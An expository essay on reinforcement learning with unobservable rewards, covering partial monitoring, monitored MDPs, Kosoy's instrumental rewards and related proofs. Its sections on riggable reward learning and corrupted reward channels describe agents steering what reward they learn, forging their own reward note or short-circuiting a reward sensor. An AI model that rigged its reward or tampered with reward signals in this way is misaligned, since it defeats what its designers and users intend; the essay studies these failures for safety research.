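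Schulze and Evans therefore turn to BAMCP, an algorithm that plans by simulating many possible futures from the agent's current belief. With unlimited simulations, it converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. With a realistic number, it can enter what they call a vicious circle. To judge whether a question is worth asking, BAMCP simulates what happens afterwards, using a simple learner to choose the actions. The learner improves only when the real agent asks questions, but the agent asks only if the simulations show a benefit, and they show none if the learner can't use the answer. In their experiments, BAMCP asked far too rarely. Leaving missing rewards to the agent is therefore a complete answer in principle, but in practice it takes a good deal of special engineering, some of which their modified algorithm supplies.

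### Filling in the blank

An agent that has a belief about its rewards doesn't have to leave the blanks empty. It can enter the expected value of the reward, given everything it has seen. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* by Vanessa Kosoy defines this perceived effective reward for a history $h_n$ of actions and observations that leads to the state $s_n$:

$$\mathrm{ER}(h_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n) \mid h_n\big].$$

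The expectation covers both the hidden state and the unknown task, with the agent's prior as the starting point. For every policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\,\mathrm{ER}(h_n)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(s_n)\Big],$$

so the agent ranks policies exactly as it would have done with the real rewards. The proof is just that the average of the averages is the overall average. Imagine 100 robots in 100 homes, and suppose a spill is worth −1 in 95 of the homes and 0 in the other five. Each robot spills once while nobody is looking and writes down −0.95. Together they write down −95, which is also the true total.

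This seems to be the strongest argument against special formalisms. The agent now has a number at every step, the ordinary theory of expected utility applies, and the unseen spill counts against the agent. People reason this way too. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will usually not see the result when it occurs, and may never see it, but she can still compare charities by the good she expects each one to do.

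The same approach can handle a reward that arrives after the agent no longer exists. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. No reward signal could reach the robot afterwards, yet blocking the bullets may be the best policy. An agent that assigns rewards to unseen states in its model of the world can choose that policy. Kosoy grants that allowing unobservable rewards makes such cases easy, but it has the serious drawback of giving up any guarantee that the agent will learn to do well.

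The replacement is only as good as the prior behind it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which an agent finds gold bars if it goes up and a snake if it goes right. If it goes left, it finds either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but it can never see which. Suppose the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1. An agent that uses expected values goes left whenever it gives the treasure a probability above 0.75, and it will keep going left forever even if the snake is there. Kazemipour and colleagues prefer a pessimistic agent, which takes the gold because the treasure might be a snake. Which agent does better depends on what is actually on the left, which neither agent can learn.

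### A critic inside the organism

If the agent fills in missing rewards, it learns from numbers it has produced itself. This is less odd than it may sound, because animals do something similar all the time. When a monkey eats a fig, the pleasure comes from its own brain rather than from the forest.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto place the critic, which turns sensations into rewards, inside the organism, in what they call its internal environment. The learning agent is then only part of the animal, and its reward comes from another part. Evolution selects animals for fitness rather than reward, so it favours critics whose rewards lead to fit behaviour.

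On this account, a missing reward looks like a flaw in the critic. An internal critic can always produce a reward, whether or not anyone is around, so a designer who wants a robot to avoid spills should build a critic that responds to wet floors. She doesn't have to model when she will be there to give rewards. This suggestion is practical where the robot can sense what matters. For example, a moisture sensor under the sink would do more to protect the floor than a mathematical account of the owner's absences.

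But the account involves two standards, sweetness and fitness, and the animal receives a signal only for sweetness. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, so a critic that rewards sweetness can be wrong even though it always produces a reward. Fitness corresponds to the environment reward because it is the standard for judging the behaviour, and the learner uses the critic's output as an estimate of it. Putting the critic inside the organism explains why the learner always has a reward to learn from, but leaves open whether that reward is accurate.

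### What the replacement does to regret

Kosoy objects that replacing the reward with the perceived effective reward preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the agent's prior.

There are three states, $s_0$, $s_-$ and $s_+$, with rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in $s_0$ and has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$. In one possible world, $a_+$ always leads to $s_+$ and $a_-$ always leads to $s_-$. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent gives each world a probability of 1/2, and it receives the same blank observation at every step. Either action can be reversed on the next step, so there are no traps. The agent knows the reward of each state but can't tell which state it is in.

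An agent that knew its world would collect 1/2 at the start and 1 at every step after that:

$$\frac12 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The real agent learns nothing, so any policy it follows has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, for a total of $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Its regret is the difference,

$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

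With $\gamma = 0.9$, the informed agent's expected return is 9.5 and the real agent's is 5, so the regret is 4.5. Without discounting, the regret grows by 0.5 at every step after the first, without limit.

If we now replace each reward by its expected value, the perceived effective reward is 1/2 at every step, in both worlds and for every action, because every history is equally uninformative. The real agent still expects 5, but the informed agent it is compared with can't expect more than 5 either, so the regret is zero. As Kosoy explains, the informed agent now knows how the true world's observations behave, but has to compute the reward as if it didn't know the true world.

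A committed Bayesian can reply that the objection doesn't make the perceived effective reward bad advice for the agent. The informed agent's return is the same whatever the real agent does, so the policy with the lowest regret also has the highest expected utility, and the replacement doesn't change which policy that is. In this example, all policies are equally good, so the replacement can't lead the agent to a worse one.

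Measuring regret after the replacement fails as a way to evaluate a design. Suppose the designer can give the agent a sensor that shows each reward on arrival. The agent guesses on its first move, sees whether it earned 0 or 1, and chooses correctly from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected return is $0.5 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 9.05$. Its regret is 0.45 with or without the replacement, because it sees every reward. After the replacement, the blind agent has a regret of 0, so it looks better than the agent with the sensor, even though the sensor raises expected return by 4.05. With the real rewards, the blind agent's regret is 4.5 and the other agent's is still 0.45, which ranks them correctly.

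Regret is the usual measure of whether an agent has learned a task. If the agent learns, its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In this example the loss stays at half a point forever, so the task is unlearnable, and the replacement hides that. A designer who wants to know whether the robot can learn its job therefore has to keep the true rewards in the problem statement, even if she lets the robot plan with its own estimates.

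Kosoy also warns about computation. The original reward function in the example needs only three numbers, one for each state. The perceived effective reward depends on the whole history, and with two actions there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. The reward is the same for all of them in this example, but in general it won't be. An agent can avoid storing every past step by summarising its history in a belief, but Boutilier and Poole note in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that planning over beliefs also takes a lot of computation.

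A household with ten kinds of mess, each of which the owner may or may not mind, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate reward functions. If the owner's preferences about each kind are independent, the robot needs only ten probabilities, but an algorithm that receives just the expected values as ordinary rewards cannot use this structure. Kosoy's warning is about this kind of generic algorithm, so an agent built to exploit the structure may avoid much of the difficulty.

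### When the agent can steer its own lesson

So far, the agent hasn't known the reward and has either accepted a penalty to find out or used its best estimate, without trying to influence what it learned. But an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it may have a reason to prefer learning some reward functions over others. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this danger in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue.

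The child can ask either the mother or the father, and treats the first answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes $R_B$, which gives a reward of 10. If the answer is "doctor", the reward function becomes $R_D$, which gives only 1 because a doctor's career is harder. The type of failure depends on the child's prior about what the parents will say.

Suppose the parents are sure to agree, and the child gives "banker" and "doctor" a probability of 1/2 each. Then asking either one reveals a fact that was settled before the child opened its mouth. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. In general, let $\mu$ be a possible environment, $\xi$ the agent's prior over environments and $h$ a complete history. A learning process $\rho$, which gives each reward function $R$ a probability after each history, is uninfluenceable if some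 rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The agent's actions can change which evidence it has about the environment. They can't change which reward function goes with the environment.

At the other extreme, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will then choose the easier career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning the average reward function the agent expects to end up with depends on its policy. A process is unriggable if that average, $\sum_R P(R \mid h,\rho)\,R$ over the possible histories, is the same for every policy and from every point the agent might have reached.

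In an intermediate case, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. If the parents' answers are like two independent coin tosses, asking either one leads to $R_B$ half of the time and $R_D$ half of the time, so the child can't rig the odds. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's reward function still depends on whom it asks, so there is no fact about the right career for it to discover.

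Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. Both processes give every policy the same value, so they have the same optimal behaviour. However, the uninfluenceable process may need strange reward functions. In the example of the independent parents, it assigns the function $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$ to the world where both say "banker", and this function doesn't correspond to either career.

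An unriggable process may still be open to abuse. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The probability that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 whether or not it presses the switch. The agent presses it because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

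Riggable processes are worse. If the child who knows both answers gets an extra penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career results, it still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ beats the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse by the standards of both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove a similar result for every riggable process: after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, its best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under all of them.

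They also ran a version of the family on a small grid, with money to the north for a banker and a stethoscope to the south for a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the agent had to walk to a parent to ask. If it asked nobody, it weighted the two careers equally. They compared this ordinary agent with a second one that took the mother's answer as the correct reward function whether or not it asked her. The table shows the reward each agent expected from its final policy and the reward that policy earned by the mother's standard.

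| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The case where both parents say "doctor" most resembles a missing reward. The ordinary agent could predict the answer perfectly, but as long as it didn't ask, it gave the banker's reward a weight of one half. This gave it a reason to leave the reward missing, so it avoided both parents and went for the money.

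A proper Bayesian agent wouldn't do this. If it knew that both parents would say "doctor", and their answers reflected the right career, it would be certain of the right career before asking. More generally, today's belief equals the average of the beliefs the agent expects to have tomorrow. The robot began with even odds on whether its owner minds spills. A spill in front of her will move that probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, so the average is still 0.5. The robot can choose how much to learn, but it can't choose an experiment that will, on average, make it believe she is more tolerant.

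Whether the owner minds a spill was a fixed fact before the robot did anything. A Bayes-adaptive agent whose prior covers fixed candidate reward functions is therefore uninfluenceable, and so is the perceived effective reward that goes with it. This no longer holds if the designer tells the robot that a spill is bad only when the owner says so. Her answer then creates the reward instead of reporting it, so the robot can gain by choosing when to ask, or by not asking.

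Armstrong and colleagues make a riggable process safe by basing its reward on what would have happened under some fixed default behaviour. A robot that must maximise the reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Forging the note gains it nothing if its reward is instead whatever would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the robot on. The second agent in the grid uses the same method, with "go straight to the mother" as its default.

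The claim that an absent supervisor would still give the same rewards if she were present has the same form. It defines the reward as what she would say, which the robot can investigate but not alter. But someone has to choose that hypothetical, and the robot can't choose it by inference. If the designer of the grid had picked "go straight to the father", the right career would have been different whenever the parents disagreed. So the agent can safely estimate the missing rewards only if the task statement has already fixed what it is estimating.

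An uninfluenceable learning process is hard to arrange for a robot whose owner wants to keep correcting it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one uninfluenceable, its designers must rigorously define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If the owner can still change her mind about spills, the robot has a reason to care when she does.

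## Proofs about what no agent can infer

Whether unobservable rewards are part of the problem or part of the agent's solution, the agent has to infer something about them, and in some tasks it never receives the evidence it needs. The most exact results on when this happens come from partial monitoring, the theory of repeated decisions in which the learner sees a signal that may not reveal its loss.

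### Games with a hidden loss

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two matrices. For each action and outcome, the loss matrix gives the loss (a negative reward) and the feedback matrix gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices but not the sequence of outcomes, which an adversary picks before the first round. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action for that sequence.

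*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a spam filter as an example. The filter can label a message "spam" or "not spam", or answer "don't know" and incur a loss of $c$.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | 1 | 2 |

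The two labels always produce the same signal, so the filter learns about its messages only when it answers "don't know".

Suppose first that the filter has only the two labels. Compare a sequence in which every message is spam with one in which none is. The filter receives the signal 1 every time in both sequences, so it behaves the same way in each. Every label it gives is wrong in exactly one of them. For any algorithm, the expected losses in the two sequences therefore add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more, while always giving the right label would lose nothing.

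With the third action, the answer depends on $c$, the loss from playing "don't know". If $p$ is the share of messages that are not spam, then "spam" loses $p$ on average and "not spam" loses $1-p$. When $c = 0.3$, "spam" is the best action if $p$ is below 0.3, "not spam" is best if $p$ is above 0.7, and "don't know" is best in between. Two actions are neighbours if the regions where they are best share a border, as "spam" and "don't know" do at $p = 0.3$. To choose between these two, the filter must learn whether $p is above or below 0.3. It can learn this by playing "don't know", which is itself one of the two neighbours, and this property is called local observability. Near the border the two actions lose about the same, so getting the information adds little loss.

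If $c = 0.8$, "don't know" is never the best action, and the two labels are neighbours at $p = 0.5$. To compare them, the filter still has to play "don't know", which loses 0.8, whereas either label would lose about 0.5. The game is globally observable, because some actions reveal the difference between the labels, but it is not locally observable.

In general, a pair of actions $a$ and $b$ is globally observable if there are weights $v$, one for each action and signal, such that for every outcome $i$

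$$\sum_{k} v(k, \Phi_{ki}) = L_{ai} - L_{bi},$$

where $L$ is the loss matrix, $\Phi$ is the feedback matrix and $k$ runs over all the actions. To compare "spam" with "not spam", the filter gives signal 1 after "don't know" a weight of −1, signal 2 after "don't know" a weight of +1, and everything else a weight of 0. A pair of neighbours is locally observable if the only actions with nonzero weights are $a$, $b$ and any action that is also best wherever $a$ and $b$ tie for best. A game has either property if all its pairs of neighbours have it.

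The classification theorem gives the minimax regret, which is the worst-case expected regret of the best possible policy.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no two actions are neighbours | 0 | $c = 0$ |
| Easy | neighbours exist, and all pairs are locally observable | grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors | $0 < c \le 0.5$ |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | grows as $T^{2/3}$ | $c > 0.5$ |
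| Hopeless | not globally observable | grows as $T$ | no "don't know" |

As Lattimore and Szepesvári recount, Bartók and colleagues (2014) proved this for nearly all games, leaving out "degenerate" ones, in which some action can tie for best but is never the only best choice. The filter with $c = 0.5$ is degenerate because "don't know" is best only when exactly half of the messages are spam, and then it ties with both labels. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification.

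A rough calculation explains the two middle rates. In the hard game with $c = 0.8$, suppose one label is better than the other by $\Delta$ per message. The filter needs about $1/\Delta^2$ questions to find out which, and each question wastes about 0.3. If it never finds out, it may waste $\Delta T$ over all the messages. The adversary does the most damage when the total waste from questions is about equal to $\Delta T$. This happens at $\Delta \approx T^{-1/3}$, where the waste is about $T^{2/3}$. In the easy game, each question wastes only about $\Delta$, so the questions waste about $1/\Delta$ in total. This equals $\Delta T$ at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where the waste is about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million messages, ignoring constants, the waste is 1,000 in the easy game and 10,000 in the hard one, compared with at least 500,000 for a filter that can't ask.

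Minimax regret assumes the best policy, so the class depends only on the game. A poor algorithm can have higher regret than the minimax, but better inference can't move the filter into another class. The designer can change the class by adding a "don't know" button or by lowering its penalty from 0.8 to 0.3.

The classification also applies beyond toy examples. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) describes a system that either serves a weak model's answer or queries a strong model. Serving the weak answer never reveals whether it was correct, so the system has the same problem as the spam filter. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives lower bounds with the same three growth rates for linear games, in which the hidden outcome is a vector instead of an item on a finite list.

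### Tasks that produce the same records

The spam filter's task is easier than the household robot's because its answers don't affect the next message and it is given the loss for every outcome in advance. The robot's actions change its state, and it has to discover its rewards. In the appendix to *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi and colleagues apply some of the vocabulary of partial monitoring to such tasks. They ask whether any single policy would be right in every task the agent might face, but don't derive growth rates.

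Two tasks $m_1$ and $m_2$ are indistinguishable if, for every policy $\pi$ and every finite record $\tau$ of states, actions and observed rewards,

$$P(\tau \mid m_1, \pi) = P(\tau \mid m_2, \pi).$$

Suppose the robot spends each evening either washing dishes, which the owner scores, or mopping the cellar, which nobody ever scores. All rewards lie between −1 and 1, and washing dishes is worth 0.5. Mopping is worth 1 in one house and −1 in another, where it ruins the floorboards in a way the robot can't detect. The robot's records have the same probabilities in both houses, so the houses are indistinguishable to the robot.

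A task $m$ is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every task $m'$ indistinguishable from it:

$$\bigcap_{m' \sim m} \Pi^*_{m'} \neq \varnothing,$$

where $\Pi^*_{m'}$ is the set of optimal policies for $m'$. The cellar task is unsolvable, because only mopping is optimal in the first house and only washing dishes is optimal in the second.

So no algorithm can learn an optimal policy in every task of an unsolvable class. An algorithm's choices depend only on its record and perhaps on chance. Each record is as likely in one house as in the other, so a robot that settles on mopping with probability 0.9 in one house does the same in the other. A robot that is certain to learn the best policy for the first house is therefore certain to learn that same policy in the second, where it is the worst. The same reasoning covers any unsolvable class, because every policy is suboptimal in at least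 one of its tasks.

Despite this result, an algorithm can be optimal by luck. Parisi and colleagues point out that one with a fixed policy is optimal wherever that policy happens to be right. For example, a robot built to mop every evening does perfectly in the first house without learning anything.

The appendix also contains a lemma that needs correcting, which states that a task is unsolvable if and only if some indistinguishable task shares no optimal policy with it. Suppose mopping is really worth 0.5, the same as the dishes. Every policy is then optimal in this house, so this house shares an optimal policy with every other house. But the task is still unsolvable by the definition, because the robot can't rule out the houses where only one of the chores is best. The impossibility proof relies only on the definition, so the error in the lemma doesn't affect it.

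The choice of which tasks to compare matters more. Parisi and colleagues compare all tasks that have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. Taken literally, that includes tasks with different monitor functions. A robot that sees a number for every chore would then have to consider that its monitor might report the opposite of the truth, so its task would be unsolvable even though it is fully monitored. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* avoids this problem by comparing only tasks with the same monitor function and assuming that the function is truthful.

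Some unsolvable tasks still leave the agent something to learn. Parisi and colleagues describe a grid in which one cell never shows its reward, while a goal elsewhere gives a visible reward of +1. The agent can't know whether to walk through the hidden cell, but it can learn that collecting only zeros is a mistake in every task it might be facing. They call a task "hopeless" only if the observations can't rule out any reward function, as when the monitor hides every reward. The agent can then only maximise the monitor rewards. In partial monitoring, the word is broader, and a game is hopeless if the learner can't compare one pair of neighbouring actions, even if it can compare all the others. A hopeless game is therefore closer to what Parisi and colleagues call an unsolvable task than to what they call a hopeless one.

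### One hidden reward

Kazemipour and colleagues use a simpler test, which counts a task as unsolvable if even one environment reward is never observable. They reason that an agent can't learn to seek or avoid an action if it can never know that the action has the highest or lowest reward. This is true of the cellar when the dishes are worth 0.5. But the test is stricter than the definition in Parisi and colleagues, and the two can give different results even with only two actions.

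Suppose the owner's marks show that washing dishes is worth 1, the maximum reward. Mopping may be worth anything from −1 to 1, so washing dishes is optimal in every house the robot might be in, and the task is solvable by the definition. By the stricter test it is unsolvable, because the robot never sees the reward for mopping. The example requires the robot to know that 1 is the maximum. Otherwise, mopping might be worth 2, and the task would be unsolvable by either standard.

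In this case the disagreement doesn't change what the robot does. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent assumes the worst about rewards it can never see, so it washes the dishes. But suppose the dishes are worth −1, the minimum. Mopping can't be worse, so a robot that always mops is optimal in every house. A robot that assumes the worst about mopping, however, values the two chores equally and has no reason to prefer mopping, even though it might be better.

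A hidden reward may also be harmless when the agent can't avoid it. If the robot has to cross the cellar at the start of every shift, the unseen reward for crossing adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the task may well be solvable.

The stricter test is easier to apply because a designer only has to look for a reward that never appears, while the definition requires her to find the optimal policies of possibly infinitely many tasks. A hidden reward is a good warning that something might be unlearnable, but it doesn't prove that the agent needs to learn it.

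### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* restricts which rewards a task may have instead of classifying tasks with hidden rewards. The problem in Kosoy's three-state example was that two states had different rewards although no observation could ever tell them apart. She compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists. Caring about people in Africa is different, because somebody can check whether they are alive and well.

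Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state is a forecast that gives the probability of every possible observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations. Two situations that produce the same forecast are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

The reward must also treat a mixture of states as a lottery. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are instrumental states and $p$ is a probability, then

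$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

A reward function that satisfies this equation and is continuous is an instrumental reward function.

The equation excludes some rewards that seem testable. Suppose the robot makes soup, and each sample is large enough for only one test, either for salt or for nuts. In one kitchen, half of the soups would pass both tests and the other half would pass neither. In another kitchen, half would pass only the salt test and the other half only the nut test. Whichever test the robot chooses, the soup passes half of the time in both kitchens, so no experiment can tell the kitchens apart. If a soup earns 1 for being able to pass both tests and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.5 in the first kitchen and 0 in the second. This reward is not instrumental because it differs between kitchens that the robot can't distinguish. The equation does allow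 a reward equal to the fraction of the two tests that a soup would pass, which averages 0.5 in both kitchens.

The robot can estimate the acceptable reward by tossing a coin to choose a test and recording 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Kosoy's theorem is that something like this is always possible. For every instrumental reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment $\pi$ that ends with probability 1 in every environment, and a rule $r$ that gives each record $h$ of the experiment a score between −2 and 2, such that

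$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\big[r(h)\big].$$

The expected score equals the reward, so the estimate is unbiased. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end, together with any bounded scoring rule, defines an instrumental reward function.

The theorem allows a single score to be far from the truth, as when a soup that would pass one of the two tests gets a 0 or a 1. Averaging over many trials helps only if the agent can return to the same state. An experiment that is certain to end may still take a very long time, and Kosoy needs a further condition on the reward function to bound its average length.

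The experiment also estimates the reward as it was at the start, and may destroy what it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy uses levers to control mechanical arms inside a closed box, which also contains scrap metal and mice that wreak havoc. Sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. It can learn which lever movements produce paperclips by opening the shutter now and then, but to keep any paperclips it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it can almost never observe its reward.

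Some experiments are much gentler. Kosoy describes a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It always knows which ball is where, but it must weigh some balls to find out whether it has put them in the right bins.

A wet kitchen floor meets Kosoy's condition because the robot could press a sponge to it. The wetness changes the forecast, so the spill can count at the time even if the floor dries before anyone tests it. The owner's dislike of spills can also count if she would tell the robot about it when asked. The reward must be the same in any two homes where every possible test and question would produce the same results.

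Kosoy also considers a looser kind of reward that depends on the agent's history as well as its present state. For example, a robot might be rewarded for putting a vase back where it originally stood. It can estimate such a reward only while it remembers the history. Kosoy prefers the narrower kind because a history-dependent reward can make any behaviour optimal, so it can't distinguish intelligent behaviour from unintelligent.

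### After the agent's own destruction

The condition is a problem for the bodyguard robot, whose sacrifice makes sense only if the reward depends on whether the person survives. Kosoy's mathematics assumes an endless sequence of actions and observations, so it does not represent the agent's death. She discusses several ways to include it.

The simplest way to represent an agent's death is with a special observation that it receives forever afterward. But then every death produces the same forecast and must have the same reward. A robot that sacrifices itself to save a person would get the same reward whether the person lives or dies, so it would have no reason to check that its sacrifice was going to help anybody.

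Alternatively, the agent could imagine itself as a ghost that can still observe the world but can't act on it. For instance, an AI connected to a room's camera might expect the video to continue after its shutdown. The forecasts would then differ according to what happened in the room. Kosoy calls this a "very fragile construct" and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

Her most promising suggestion is to add an advisor who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. States in which the agent is dead could then have any rewards, but the rewards for states in which it is alive would still have to be instrumental. She thinks it plausible that such an agent could provably learn to do well, but leaves the proof to future work.

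It seems reasonable for the bodyguard to care about what happens after its destruction, just as people who buy life insurance care about what happens after they die. Kosoy's condition is better understood as a limit on what an agent can learn from its own experience. Beyond that limit, someone else has to supply the values, and the advisor is one way to do that.

### False rewards

An agent can tell when a reward is missing, but it can't tell from the reward alone that it is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the paper's model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward $\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$.

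"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each task with a mirror task whose true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$. The mirror task's corruption function undoes this change and then applies the original corruption, so the observed rewards are the same. Any policy therefore behaves identically in both tasks, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step.

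Suppose the robot has ten hours to spend in the shower or baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 per hour for showering and 0 per hour for baking. Either these are the true rewards, or the true rewards are 0 for showering and 1 for baking. A robot that showers for $k$ hours earns $k$ in the first case and $10-k$ in the second, and it could have earned 10 in either. Its regret is therefore $10-k$ or $k$, and the larger of the two is never below 5. The worst policy has a regret of 10. The argument is almost the same as the one for the spam filter that can't ask, even though this robot receives a number every hour.

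Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They take the theorem as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. It also shows why monitored MDPs depend so heavily on the assumption that the monitor is truthful. Keeping the monitor separate from the environment wouldn't be enough, since it could still invert every reward without affecting the task.

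A Bayesian agent can still do badly when the corruption is milder. In a second theorem, at most two states give false rewards, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. The agent treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises its expected true reward. Yet with ten states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret can be as high as 0.9 per step, when the largest possible reward is 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward, given its prior and the rewards it observed. Another task produces the same observed rewards, but there the agent's chosen state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. The agent sees each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that these two observed rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues get better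 results when the agent can also learn a state's reward from somewhere else.

This theorem is about the worst task in the class. If the agent's prior is well founded and gives that task a very low probability, the agent may still do well on average. Bayesian reasoning doesn't protect the agent when the prior is wrong and the observations can't correct it.

### Where the theorems leave observability

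To prove any of these results, one has to specify which signals can follow which events. Without the feedback matrix, nobody can work out whether the spam filter's game is easy or hopeless, and without a restriction on the corruption function, no robot can be guaranteed to do well. A designer who wants to know in advance what her agent can learn therefore has to specify what it can observe. Partial monitoring does this with a table and Kosoy does it with the environment's ordinary observations, so she doesn't need a monitor with its own states and actions.

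The proofs also don't show that a robot with a prior is behaving badly. A robot that mops because its prior favours the first house is in the same position as the agent that always goes left in the hope of a treasure chest. The theorem about unsolvable tasks implies only that mopping is a mistake in the other house.

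## Proofs about what an agent can still achieve

In most homes the owner eventually sees each chore, so a fairly simple algorithm can find the best policy in the long run, even though it doesn't observe many of the rewards. The original theory of monitored MDPs includes a theorem to this effect for tasks with finitely many states and actions. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the source of the corridor with two coins, lists the theorem's three conditions.

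- The agent can get from any joint state (the environment's state together with the monitor's) to any other.
- For every environment reward, there is some situation in which the agent can see it.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the environment reward or ⊥.

### A table of average rewards

The algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the next state. It can't do this with ⊥. The variant therefore keeps a second table, $\hat R$, with the average of all the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average at every step:

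$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\hat R(s^e,a^e) + r^m + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the joint state and action, $s'$ is the next joint state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot spills water while its owner is out. The average reward for spills in its table is −1, the monitor reward is 0, and the next state has a value of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expression in brackets is $-1 + 0 + 1.8 = 0.8$. If the old estimate was 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.9. A robot that treated the unobserved reward as zero would have raised its estimate to 1.4.

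The proof starts with a robot that never entirely stops exploring. Because every joint state stays reachable, the robot visits each one infinitely often. Without this condition, a robot could lock itself in the garage on its first day and might never learn about the kitchen. Because every reward is visible somewhere, the robot also keeps collecting numbers for each entry in $\hat R$, which the unscored cellar lacked. The monitor is truthful, so those numbers are environment rewards, and their average should approach the true mean. From then on, the update is almost the same as ordinary Q-learning with visible rewards, which is known to converge if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent explores less and less often.

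The step from truthful marks to a correct average has a gap. The owner who only complains and the owner who looks half of the time give the robot the same mixture of marks and blanks for hurried trips. Suppose a slow trip is worth −0.5 in both houses and always gets a mark. Both owners are truthful, and both houses meet all three conditions. But hurrying averages 0 in the first house and −1 in the second, so it is better than going slowly only in the first, and no algorithm can find the best policy in both.

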